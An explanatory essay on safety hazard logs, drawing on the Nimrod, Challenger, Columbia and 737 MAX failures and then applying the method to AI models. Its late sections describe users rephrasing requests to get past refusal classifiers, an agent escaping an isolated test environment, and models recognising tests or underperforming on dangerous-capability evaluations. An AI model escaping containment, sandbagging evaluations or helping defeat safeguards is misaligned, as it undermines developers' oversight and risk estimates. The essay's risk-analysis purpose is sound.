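Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, wrote the official inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Much of it concerns the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team had drawn up a few years earlier, with QinetiQ, another defence company, as independent adviser. In passages quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

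BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the Review's summary. The fire hazard from the cross-feed duct (H73) was in both groups.

A hazard should stay open until its controls are confirmed. At the handover in 2004, BAE Systems did not disclose to its customer, the ministry, how much work it had left undone. If it had said so plainly, the ministry could have finished the work. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

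*The Nimrod Review* found that QinetiQ's representative attended the meeting without having read BAE Systems' reports, and that QinetiQ later supported the sign-off. The project team had not read the reports carefully. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73, the fire hazard, tolerable. Until then, the log had still shown that the assessment of H73 was unfinished.

The people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, were the most likely to notice the mistake, but none of them helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed. The case also failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where the fire started.

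Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that somebody had made a mistake in the hazard assessment. According to a BBC report copied in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he said the aircraft would not have been passed as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew later. The Ministry of Defence apologised when the Review came out.

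Critics have challenged the Review's history of the failures. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, its chapter on the years 1998 to 2006, describes severe financial pressure, including a goal of cutting the logistics organisation's costs by 20%. A critic's web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the decline began earlier and that Haddon-Cave disregarded audits showing this. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, says that the direct airworthiness budget had three consecutive cuts of 28% from 1991. If the critics are right, the Review may have blamed some of the wrong officers, but the safety case would be no better.

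### Challenger: a problem marked closed five days before launch

Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint in the Shuttle's booster rockets. On 28 January 1986 a joint on *Challenger* leaked hot gas, and the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. By 1985 the gas had damaged the rings on many flights. After a flight that April, engineers found that the main ring in one nozzle joint had never sealed. The gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, and they had predicted 0.070 inches at most. It had also begun to erode the backup ring.

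In July Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a *launch constraint* on the problem. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stands until engineers have resolved the problem or have sufficient reason to conclude that it won't occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the level above. The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but *Challenger*'s leak came from a field joint, a different type. The report tracking erosion in field joints listed no constraint.

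In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close its old problems, particularly those open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring entries, some of which were plans for future tests. In its letter to NASA, Thiokol acknowledged that engineers would not fully resolve the problem for some time. When the Commission asked Russell why he would close a problem that he was still trying to fix, he said he had been asked to do it.

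On 23 January, staff at Marshall entered the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was an error. He said he had decided to keep the problem open, but the people who ran the tracking system had acted on Thiokol's letter. He added that this was why the constraint did not come up at the readiness review for *Challenger*'s flight.

The dates only partly support him. The final readiness review was on 15 January, eight days before the closing entry. At the time of the review, the log recorded only that Thiokol had submitted its closure. The Commission also found no mention of the constraint in the briefing documents for any earlier readiness review. The false closure may have removed a last chance of a warning, but Marshall had been launching despite the problem for months.

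### Columbia: foam loss that became routine

During launch, a piece of insulating foam came off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and damaged the wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, and its seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes the Shuttle designers' requirement that no debris come from the critical zone of the tank, apart from normal wear of its surface in the heat of ascent. They designed the heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a paper clip dropped from waist height. But debris damaged the Shuttle on every flight, starting with the first in 1981, after which technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles.

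Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near one of the points where the tank was attached to the Shuttle. The Board found six losses from this ramp before *Columbia*'s last flight:

| Flight | What NASA did |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | Closed the anomaly after repairing the Shuttle; the closing documents said nothing about stopping the foam loss |
| January 1990 | Closed it after making small holes to release trapped gas, a cause that nobody had confirmed |
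| June 1992 | One office closed it as an "accepted flight risk", another as "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| October 1992 and March 1994 | Nothing, because nobody noticed the missing foam until after the accident |
| October 2002 | Declined to declare an anomaly and ordered a study |

NASA defined an accepted risk as one that was known and understood, and whose circumstances were unlikely to happen again. In 1992 nobody had established why the foam came off, and it had already happened three times. The left ramp eventually lost foam on about 10% of the flights that were photographed well enough to tell.

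After the October 2002 loss, NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an *in-flight anomaly*. That would have required someone to resolve the problem, or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. Managers instead gave the tank's project office until 5 December to find the cause, although the next Shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s planned return.

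### Which mistakes each case shows

The three cases share several mistakes:

| How a hazard comes to look settled | Nimrod | *Challenger* | *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned or unproven control | | Future tests offered as reasons to close | Holes in the foam |
| Reclassification | H73 rated tolerable | | Foam loss called an accepted risk, then not an anomaly |
| Reference to a document nobody checked | Reports the adviser had not read | Chart citing an out-of-date review | |
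| Past survival | 30 years of flying | 24 earlier flights | Earlier foam losses |
| Deadline or payment | Rushed work; long documents to justify invoices | Request to close old entries | Space station schedule |
| Reviewers who rely on each other | Manufacturer, project team and adviser | Senior managers relying on lower reviews | |

**Planned controls.** Thiokol was far from a fix when it asked to close the O-ring entries. In August 1985 it had sent NASA 43 design ideas for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. A plan like this may justify accepting the present risk for a few flights, but not closing the entry.

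A hazard can be correctly reclassified while its records keep the old category. In December 1982 Marshall moved the field joint into a more serious category because tests had shown that the backup ring might not seal. Most of the problem reports kept the old category, and the tracking system still had it five weeks after the accident. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought this might have led some managers to believe that the joint had a working backup.

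**Unchecked references.** In January 1985 a Shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then, and gas damaged O-rings in both boosters. Thiokol's 18-page analysis for the next readiness review mentioned the cold, but by the time it reached NASA headquarters it had been reduced to a one-page chart. The chart described the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, and cited a review from March 1984. Marshall had stopped counting on that redundancy in 1982. Anybody who had looked up the cited review would have found that it was ten months older than the cold-weather damage and so couldn't have assessed it.

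Haddon-Cave cites a similar trap described by Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York. A diagram contains the claim that engineers have dealt acceptably with every hazard and a reference to the hazard log, where the evidence is less straightforward.

**Having survived a hazard before is weak evidence that it can be closed.** By the rule for clean tests, 24 safe flights show only that the chance of losing a Shuttle is below about 12% per flight. Even that assumes the next flight will be like the earlier ones, and *Challenger*'s joint was colder than on any of them, at about 31°F. Managers knew that the Shuttle had survived four losses of bipod foam, but four survivals are consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 53% each time.

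The Nimrod had a much longer record, with 30 years of flying. This was real evidence about the fleet, but the aircraft were ageing and flying more demanding missions. The record also made the safety case seem a formality, and the Nimrod Review describes the work on it as a "tickbox" exercise.

**Deadlines and payments.** The request to Thiokol shows how a target for closing old entries can produce closures without any engineering. At the time of the bipod decision, NASA was trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a set date, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the resulting schedule pressure intense. The evidence on payment is less direct. Haddon-Cave says contractors often wrote overlong safety cases for "invoice justification", which is an incentive to produce documents rather than to close entries. A contract that paid for each closed entry would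 create a stronger temptation to close hazards too early or only on paper.

**Reviewers who rely on each other.** Three organisations took part in the Nimrod handover, and each could assume that another had checked the hazards. Extra signatures add little assurance if the signatories have not read the evidence. At NASA, the official in charge of Shuttle flights left a July 1985 review believing that a stronger leak test had dealt with the erosion. Nobody told him that the stronger test was blowing holes in the putty that protected the rings, which gave the gas a path to them.

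### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the *Challenger* launch decision and described a pattern she called the *normalisation of deviance*. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises it as people gradually redefining an anomaly as normal. Poor communication between the layers of an organisation, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy", makes this worse.

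The theory explains how careful people can reach a reckless position in small steps. When gas first damaged the O-rings, engineers let flights continue. They calculated that erosion would not exceed 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. They then compared the damage on each new flight with the damage on earlier flights, not with the original expectation of no damage. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette".

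The *Columbia* investigators found the same pattern in the foam decisions, but Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of their report that makes the comparison, so it is not an independent test of her theory. Haddon-Cave also applied her term to the Nimrod's history of fuel leaks. He may have found the pattern partly because he was looking for it, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that his Review devotes most of a chapter to *Columbia*.

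One objection is that many engineers never came to see the damage as normal. In January 1979 a Marshall branch chief, John Miller, called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". In late 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had a fix. On this view, managers overruled people who saw the danger, and talk of a shared culture understates the managers' responsibility.

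The record partly supports Vaughan, though, because even one of the strongest critics had accepted some of the damage. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had warned in July 1985 that a failure could kill a crew, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions, because tests showed the backup ring could seal in the first moments after ignition. He objected to the launch because it would be colder than any before.

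Structural secrecy explains less, because NASA headquarters received a briefing in August 1985 that listed all the earlier erosion. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, also questions whether bad communication was the main problem.

The theory is also harder to apply before an accident than after one, because engineers constantly find unexpected wear and much of it turns out to be harmless. A practical way to tell harmless wear from dangerous wear is to write down the maximum erosion expected and the reason for it. If erosion stays below that maximum for the predicted reason, the engineers may understand it. When it reached 0.171 inches against a predicted maximum of 0.070, they had good evidence that they did not understand it.

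### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

An independent reviewer can take a random sample of entries and read the evidence behind each one. On the Nimrod, where 40% of the hazards were open, a reviewer who picked ten at random would have had a 99.4% chance of finding at least one open hazard. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare mistakes. If 8 of 400 closed entries are wrong, a sample of 40 will miss all eight about 43% of the time. Reviewers should therefore read every entry that could lead to a death and sample the rest.

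They also need to look beyond the documents. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave wanted front-line crews to help write and maintain safety cases, and the ministry to shorten them and rename them "risk cases". The ministry's current procedures still refer to safety cases.

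The authority to close an entry should belong to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready, and he could both impose the constraint and waive it. Marshall's quality director reported to James Kingsbury, the head of engineering, and Russell understood that Kingsbury was the one who wanted old problems closed. Kingsbury was concerned about the O-rings and had written three months earlier that they needed priority attention, but a quality office under his control was badly placed to refuse him.

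Ageing reports, which show how long each entry has been open, can draw attention to neglected work. They can also prompt people to close entries just to shorten the list, as Marshall's request did. Each report should show how severe each problem is and what work remains, and it should go to somebody who can pay for that work. Managers should get no credit for a closure until a reviewer has confirmed the fix.

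Recording minority opinions helps only if somebody has to answer them. Miller had already written to his superior about the joint in January 1978, and he sent the 1979 memo after a year without a response. The Commission found no reply to that memo either. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold, but a Marshall manager decided not to tell the officials above him. The Commission thought those officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The person who accepts the risk should therefore receive any objection to closing a serious hazard and have to reply in writing.

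Nobody seems to have tested these measures in a controlled way, and NASA's history is discouraging. The *Challenger* commission found that safety offices worked under the people they were meant to check. Seventeen years later, NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation, but the Board found that safety staff still lacked independence and often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. Some of the reviewers who checked NASA's return to flight later wrote, in observations published by SpaceRef, that its leaders had concentrated on the Board's 15 return-to-flight recommendations and missed the deeper organisational problems.

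The Shuttle then flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three.

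## When must a closed hazard be reopened?

An acceptance covers a particular system, used in a particular way and place. When the infusion pump company's executive signed for the over-delivery hazard in November, the acceptance covered one version of the pump, in hospitals that test its flow monitor once a year. If any of this changes, or somebody learns that the evidence was wrong, the acceptance no longer applies, and the company has to reopen the entry, check the evidence and get a new decision.

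Reopening an entry means that work on the hazard is outstanding again, and that somebody with authority must decide whether people may keep using the product in the meantime. The product doesn't always have to be withdrawn.

### Events that should reopen an entry

The UK Ministry of Defence tells its teams to update the hazard log when a change to the design, a procedure or the operating environment creates a hazard, after a relevant incident, and when new information about a known hazard comes to light. For the pump, the triggers might look like this:

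| Trigger | Example | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Design change | Motor with a higher top speed | Tests of the drive and monitor |
| Software update | New version of the motor-control program | Audit of how programmers developed the old one |
| New use | Patients use the pump at home | Yearly test by a hospital technician |
| Incident | Patient stops breathing during a runaway | Probability estimate, and perhaps the list of causes |
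| Field data | Monitor clamps the tube more often than expected | Probability estimate |
| Failed assumption | Drive and monitor turn out to share a power supply | Multiplying their failure rates |
| Better control | Supplier offers a cheap second sensor | Reason for stopping |

When a better control becomes available, it is easy to miss because nothing about the pump has changed. The risk is the same, but it may no longer be as low as reasonably practicable. The warehouse company dealt with this by recording that it will reconsider automatic braking if the cost falls below £15,000.

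The company can also set a trigger for field data in advance. It can't wait for deaths, since it expects only one in two million pump lives, but it can count how often the monitor clamps the tube to stop a runaway. If one unchecked runaway in ten would kill and the monitor misses one in 1,000, the estimate implies a runaway on about one pump in 200. The monitor should therefore clamp the tube about ten times over 2,000 pump lives. If it does so 20 times, the estimated risk of death doubles to one in a million, which is rated Serious. Chance alone would produce 20 or more clampings in only about one in 300 such periods. The entry could therefore require reopening at 20 clampings, provided that the pumps record each one and hospitals send the records back.

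### Tracing a change to the hazards it affects

*Impact analysis* means finding which hazards a change affects. The Ministry of Defence warns its teams that modifications can invalidate an earlier acceptance, so they need to control changes and be able to see how each one affects the hazards.

Suppose doctors want to use the pump for emergency fluids, and the company raises its top speed from 100 to 400 millilitres an hour. The programmers may have to change only one number. The engineers then go through the log and ask what evidence relied on the old number:

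| Log entry | Evidence that relied on the old top speed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Over-delivery | 3,000 forced runaways at the old top speed | Reopen; repeat the tests |
| Mistyped rate | Dose limits for painkillers only | Reopen; set limits for the new fluids |
| Pump stops during an infusion | Battery life at the old top speed | Reopen; measure it again |
| Mains shock | None | Leave closed; record why |

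This takes an afternoon if every entry records what its evidence relied on. Otherwise somebody has to read all 400 entries, or guess.

The engineers also need to look at parts that haven't changed. The sensor that counts the motor's turns is the same as before, but a wrong count could now cause a much larger overdose. They may overlook the sensor if they examine only the parts that the change affects. After repeating the tests, they estimate the risk again, and a higher rating may require a signature from someone more senior.

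### How MCAS grew on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines on the MAX tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. The software countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how the design changed. At first MCAS worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move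 the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with their switches and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS moved it again five seconds later.

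An older version of the software, used on an Air Force refuelling tanker, could act only once per activation, had less power over the aircraft's nose and used at least two sensors. The MAX version relied on one sensor at a time. Experience with the tanker was therefore poor evidence about the MAX, even though both versions had the same name.

### What Boeing checked again

Boeing did revisit the hazard after the 2016 change, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Pilots tried an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and Boeing kept its rating of "major". A major failure might reduce the crew's control or add to their work, but Boeing would have had to treat a catastrophic failure much more strictly. It did not consider a second sensor necessary for a failure rated "major".

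The simulator moved the stabiliser but left out the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On a real flight, that fault also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so airline crews had to recognise several problems at once instead of the single one given to the test pilots.

Boeing told the NTSB that the pilots in these tests had assessed MCAS at its maximum authority. But Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing had simulated neither the full 2.5 degrees at low speed nor repeated activations, according to AirlineRatings. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports that the investigators also found that the higher limit let MCAS move the stabiliser much further than the original safety assessment specified. On either account, nobody had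 tested the sequence that the crews would face.

Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the movement and correct it immediately, without exceptional skill. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Boeing put the typical reaction time at about four seconds. When Boeing strengthened MCAS more than three years later, the ten-second result was a good reason to measure reaction times again with the full set of alarms.

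In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had counteracted a test pilot's corrections, a colleague wrote that he didn't think this was a safety issue, except that a pilot could keep countering MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had discussed repeated activation from a faulty sensor and decided that crews could manage it with familiar techniques. This assumption about pilots thus supported both the hazard rating and the decision not to redesign MCAS.

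### What the regulator knew

At about 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved the redesign. Just over three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version during flight tests. Courthouse News reports that a government watchdog found that flight-test staff did know, but the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they didn't. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* also quotes the watchdog as finding that Boeing did not submit its revised hazard assessment to the FAA. In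 that assessment, Boeing stated that a reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic.

The Department of Transportation OIG found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from several countries' aviation authorities, also found a gap in the rules. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, certification focuses on the change and the areas it affects. The sensor system was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS didn't affect it, so it fell outside that focus even though it affected MCAS. The review recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".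 It found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as MCAS developed. The Department of Transportation OIG lists its own recommendation to update the rule for changed aircraft as still open.

There were two more chances to reopen the hazard. On the flight before the Indonesian crash, a different crew encountered the same sensor fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, landed safely and reported several of the warnings to an engineer. After the crash, the FAA reviewed MCAS. Its draft of February 2019, a month before the second crash, was never finalised. The draft identified no breaches of the FAA's rules, but a design can comply with those rules and still have the wrong hazard rating.

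Boeing has since changed MCAS to use both sensors and to act only once each time they detect a steep angle.

### Updates that arrive every week

The MAX took years to develop, so Boeing had time for a full reassessment after one large change. A software company may release an update every week. If the pump maker released weekly updates and checked all 400 log entries each time, its engineers would make 20,800 checks a year. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take about three people working full time, not counting any repeated tests.

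An update that changes one number can have a large effect on patients, so skipping the review for small updates is risky. The company can save work more safely by separating the software that runs the motor from the software that draws the screen, and showing by testing that one can't interfere with the other. It then doesn't have to reopen the over-delivery entry when it changes a font. The company can also run many tests automatically, and compare each version with the one the executive accepted so that small changes don't add up unnoticed.

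Separation helps less with machine learning. When engineers retrain a model, they may change millions of its parameters at once, and they usually can't tell from the parameters which behaviour will stay the same, so they have to test it again. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review note that AI functions in medical devices may need repeated adjustments, so this testing has to be repeated too.

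### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device rules let a manufacturer describe future changes in a *predetermined change control plan* when it first applies to sell a device, and make them later without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the current advice.

A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Some modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA therefore approves a limited class of versions, together with the tests they must pass.

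For example, the maker of the breast-screening software might plan to retrain it on X-rays from more hospitals. The plan could allow a new version if, on every type of X-ray machine, the share of cancers it finds falls by no more than two percentage points and it causes no more unnecessary biopsies than the current version. Software for a different kind of scan would need a new application.

The main argument for these plans is that slow approval has risks too. If every update takes months to approve, a manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place because fixing it is too much trouble. A plan also requires the manufacturer to choose its tests before it sees the results, so it can't pick a test because the new version passes it.

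However, it can be hard to verify that a new version stays within the limits. Suppose the software finds 90% of cancers, the permitted drop is two percentage points, and the company tests the new version on X-rays from 300 women who have cancer. The 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points, which is larger than the permitted drop. To reduce the margin to two points, the company would need X-rays from about 860 such women for each type of machine. It would need fewer if it ran the old and new versions on the same X-rays, because the two versions will agree about most of them.

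Repeated testing also raises the chance that an inadequate version will pass. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate version one time in 20. If the company tests 20 inadequate versions and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Using the same X-rays every time also lets developers tune the software to them, so the company needs new ones.

A limit is much easier to enforce when it applies to something engineers set directly. If Boeing's approval had covered any version of MCAS that moved the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, anybody could have seen that 2.5 degrees was outside it. The share of cancers that a retrained model will miss has to be estimated from test X-rays, which may not include the patients it handles worst.

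### When a shared safeguard fails

One failure can reopen many closed hazards at once. Suppose an AI developer tests agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) in an environment with no internet connection. The isolation lets an agent attempt a dangerous task, such as breaking into a server, without reaching any real system. If one agent gets out, the developer has to doubt every other test and training run that relies on the same isolation, including those where nothing has gone wrong.

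The engineers would search the log for the isolation, just as the pump's engineers searched for the old top speed. If 30 entries list the isolation as a control, the engineers should reopen all 30. Pausing the affected work would reduce the danger while people look for the cause.

A restart should require more than repairing one fault. If the agent escaped through a badly configured connection, closing that connection blocks only one route. Before anyone approves a restart, people who didn't build the environment should look for other routes, and the log should record what they tried. A second escape soon after the restart would suggest that they had stopped looking too early.

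## What would it take to close a hazard posed by an AI system?

One hazard of a general-purpose AI model is that it could materially help someone make a biological weapon. The accident would be an attack with that weapon. The model may contribute by doing exactly what the user asked, without malfunctioning, like the pump that delivers 50 millilitres an hour because a nurse typed 50.

A developer can open a log entry for this hazard and follow the same steps as the pump company:

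| Step | Infusion pump | Model that could help make a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| List the causes | Lost sensor signal; software error | Knowledge from training; tools that users connect later; requests nobody anticipated |
| Add controls | New drive; flow monitor | Filtered training data; training to refuse; programs that block requests; vetted access |
| Check that they exist | Inspection of every pump | Check of the released version and its settings |
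| Check that they work | 3,000 forced runaways | Testers' attempts to get dangerous help |
| Estimate the remaining risk | One death in two million pump lives | Often a judgement in words |

The developer can check fairly easily that a safeguard is switched on. The other steps are much harder than they were for the pump.

### Causes, controls and attackers

The pump's engineers could go through its parts one by one. A model's abilities come from a vast amount of training text, and its developers may discover them only by testing. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a model can do also depends on how people phrase their requests and which tools they connect to it. A user can therefore add a cause of the hazard after the developer has finished listing the causes.

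Removing dangerous material from the training text comes closest to inherently safe design. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that this can robustly prevent models from acquiring the removed knowledge in complex fields such as science. But filters make mistakes, and some knowledge useful for making weapons is also useful for vaccine research. Developers therefore also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and use separate programs called *classifiers* to flag dangerous requests or answers.

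These controls work only some of the time, and making them stricter blocks more harmless use. Suppose people have ten million conversations about biology with a model, and 100 of them involve a would-be attacker. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will miss one attacker and block about 100,000 harmless conversations.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with conservative safeguards that sometimes caught harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In August it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early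 testing Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible because a better classifier can reduce both false alarms and misses. However, each change should reopen the hazard's log entry until somebody has measured the misses again.

Unlike the pump's motor, an attacker can look for ways around a safeguard by repeatedly rephrasing a request. If the safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer may notice and suspend the account first, but if one person finds a way through and publishes it, any user can then get past the safeguard.

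The pump's risk also falls on patients who get pain relief in return. An epidemic could reach people who have never used the model, and switching the model off wouldn't end it.

### Capability thresholds and residual risk

Most developers of the most advanced models set capability thresholds rather than estimate how much risk remains. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which the developers commit to stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for models that could help people make known weapons, and CB-2, for models that could help them make new ones.

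An estimate of residual risk needs more than the model's ability. A simple version for one year would be:

extra attacks = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × increase in each one's chance of success

Suppose 20 people a year try to use a model to carry out an attack, 5% get past the safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success by one percentage point. That gives 0.01 extra attacks a year, or one a century. If each of the three figures could be ten times higher or lower, the result could range from one extra attack in 100,000 years to ten a year.

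A capability threshold mainly concerns the last of the three figures. Ziosi and colleagues object that thresholds show harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that make it more or less likely, such as who the attackers are.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. Because they share the same underlying capabilities, both fall on the same side of any capability threshold. But their residual risks probably differ, because different people can use them and their safeguards stop different things.

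Thresholds do have a practical advantage, because testers can measure a model's ability before release, whereas nobody knows how many people would try to misuse it. A threshold can trigger safeguards before that number is known. But once the safeguards are in place, the threshold doesn't help the developer decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk, according to hugobowne in *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier risk evaluation.

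### What Anthropic's system cards claim

Developers publish their test results and conclusions about a new model in a *system card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. These would be two entries in a hazard log, because Anthropic relies on the model's inability to give serious help with new weapons but has to rely on safeguards for known ones.

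The evidence on new weapons is largely a comparison with a model assessed earlier. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. The comparison is reasonable if the earlier judgement was right, but any mistake in that judgement also affects the new one. The Shuttle's engineers had a similar problem when they compared O-ring damage with the damage on earlier flights.

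For known weapons, Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The card's summary of these findings gives no estimate of how often a determined user could get past them, how many people might try, or how much harm could follow. Without those estimates, an official asked to accept the risk would not have a rating such as "1E, Medium" to sign for.

In November, Anthropic again judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2. The blogger thezvi quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model on two demanding scientific scenarios, and graders scored their reports. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would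 take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

Thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Medical-device makers have to set their criteria before they see the results, and the same rule would help here. If the developer counts 3 out of 10 as a pass, it should say in advance whether 5 would be a fail.

The threshold has also changed. *Claude Opus 4.8*, an earlier post by thezvi, describes how Anthropic replaced a test of whether a model could significantly help attackers with one of whether it could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since expertise could be what most attackers lack. But a developer that changes a criterion as its models approach it should also report how those models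 do on the old one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a different hazard, models that act against their developer's intentions. One of its main claims is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments for this, but each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger claim if they are at least partly independent. If the same weakness in testing undermines several of them, they could fail together, as a flow monitor and a drive would if they shared a power supply.

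### Tests that a model may recognise

One such weakness is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 95% otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the tests, about 1.1% of dangerous requests will succeed in testing, compared with 5% in real use. A model might also perform below its ability on a test of dangerous knowledge, so the developer might wrongly place it below a threshold. Classifiers are less vulnerable to this problem because they run separately from the model.

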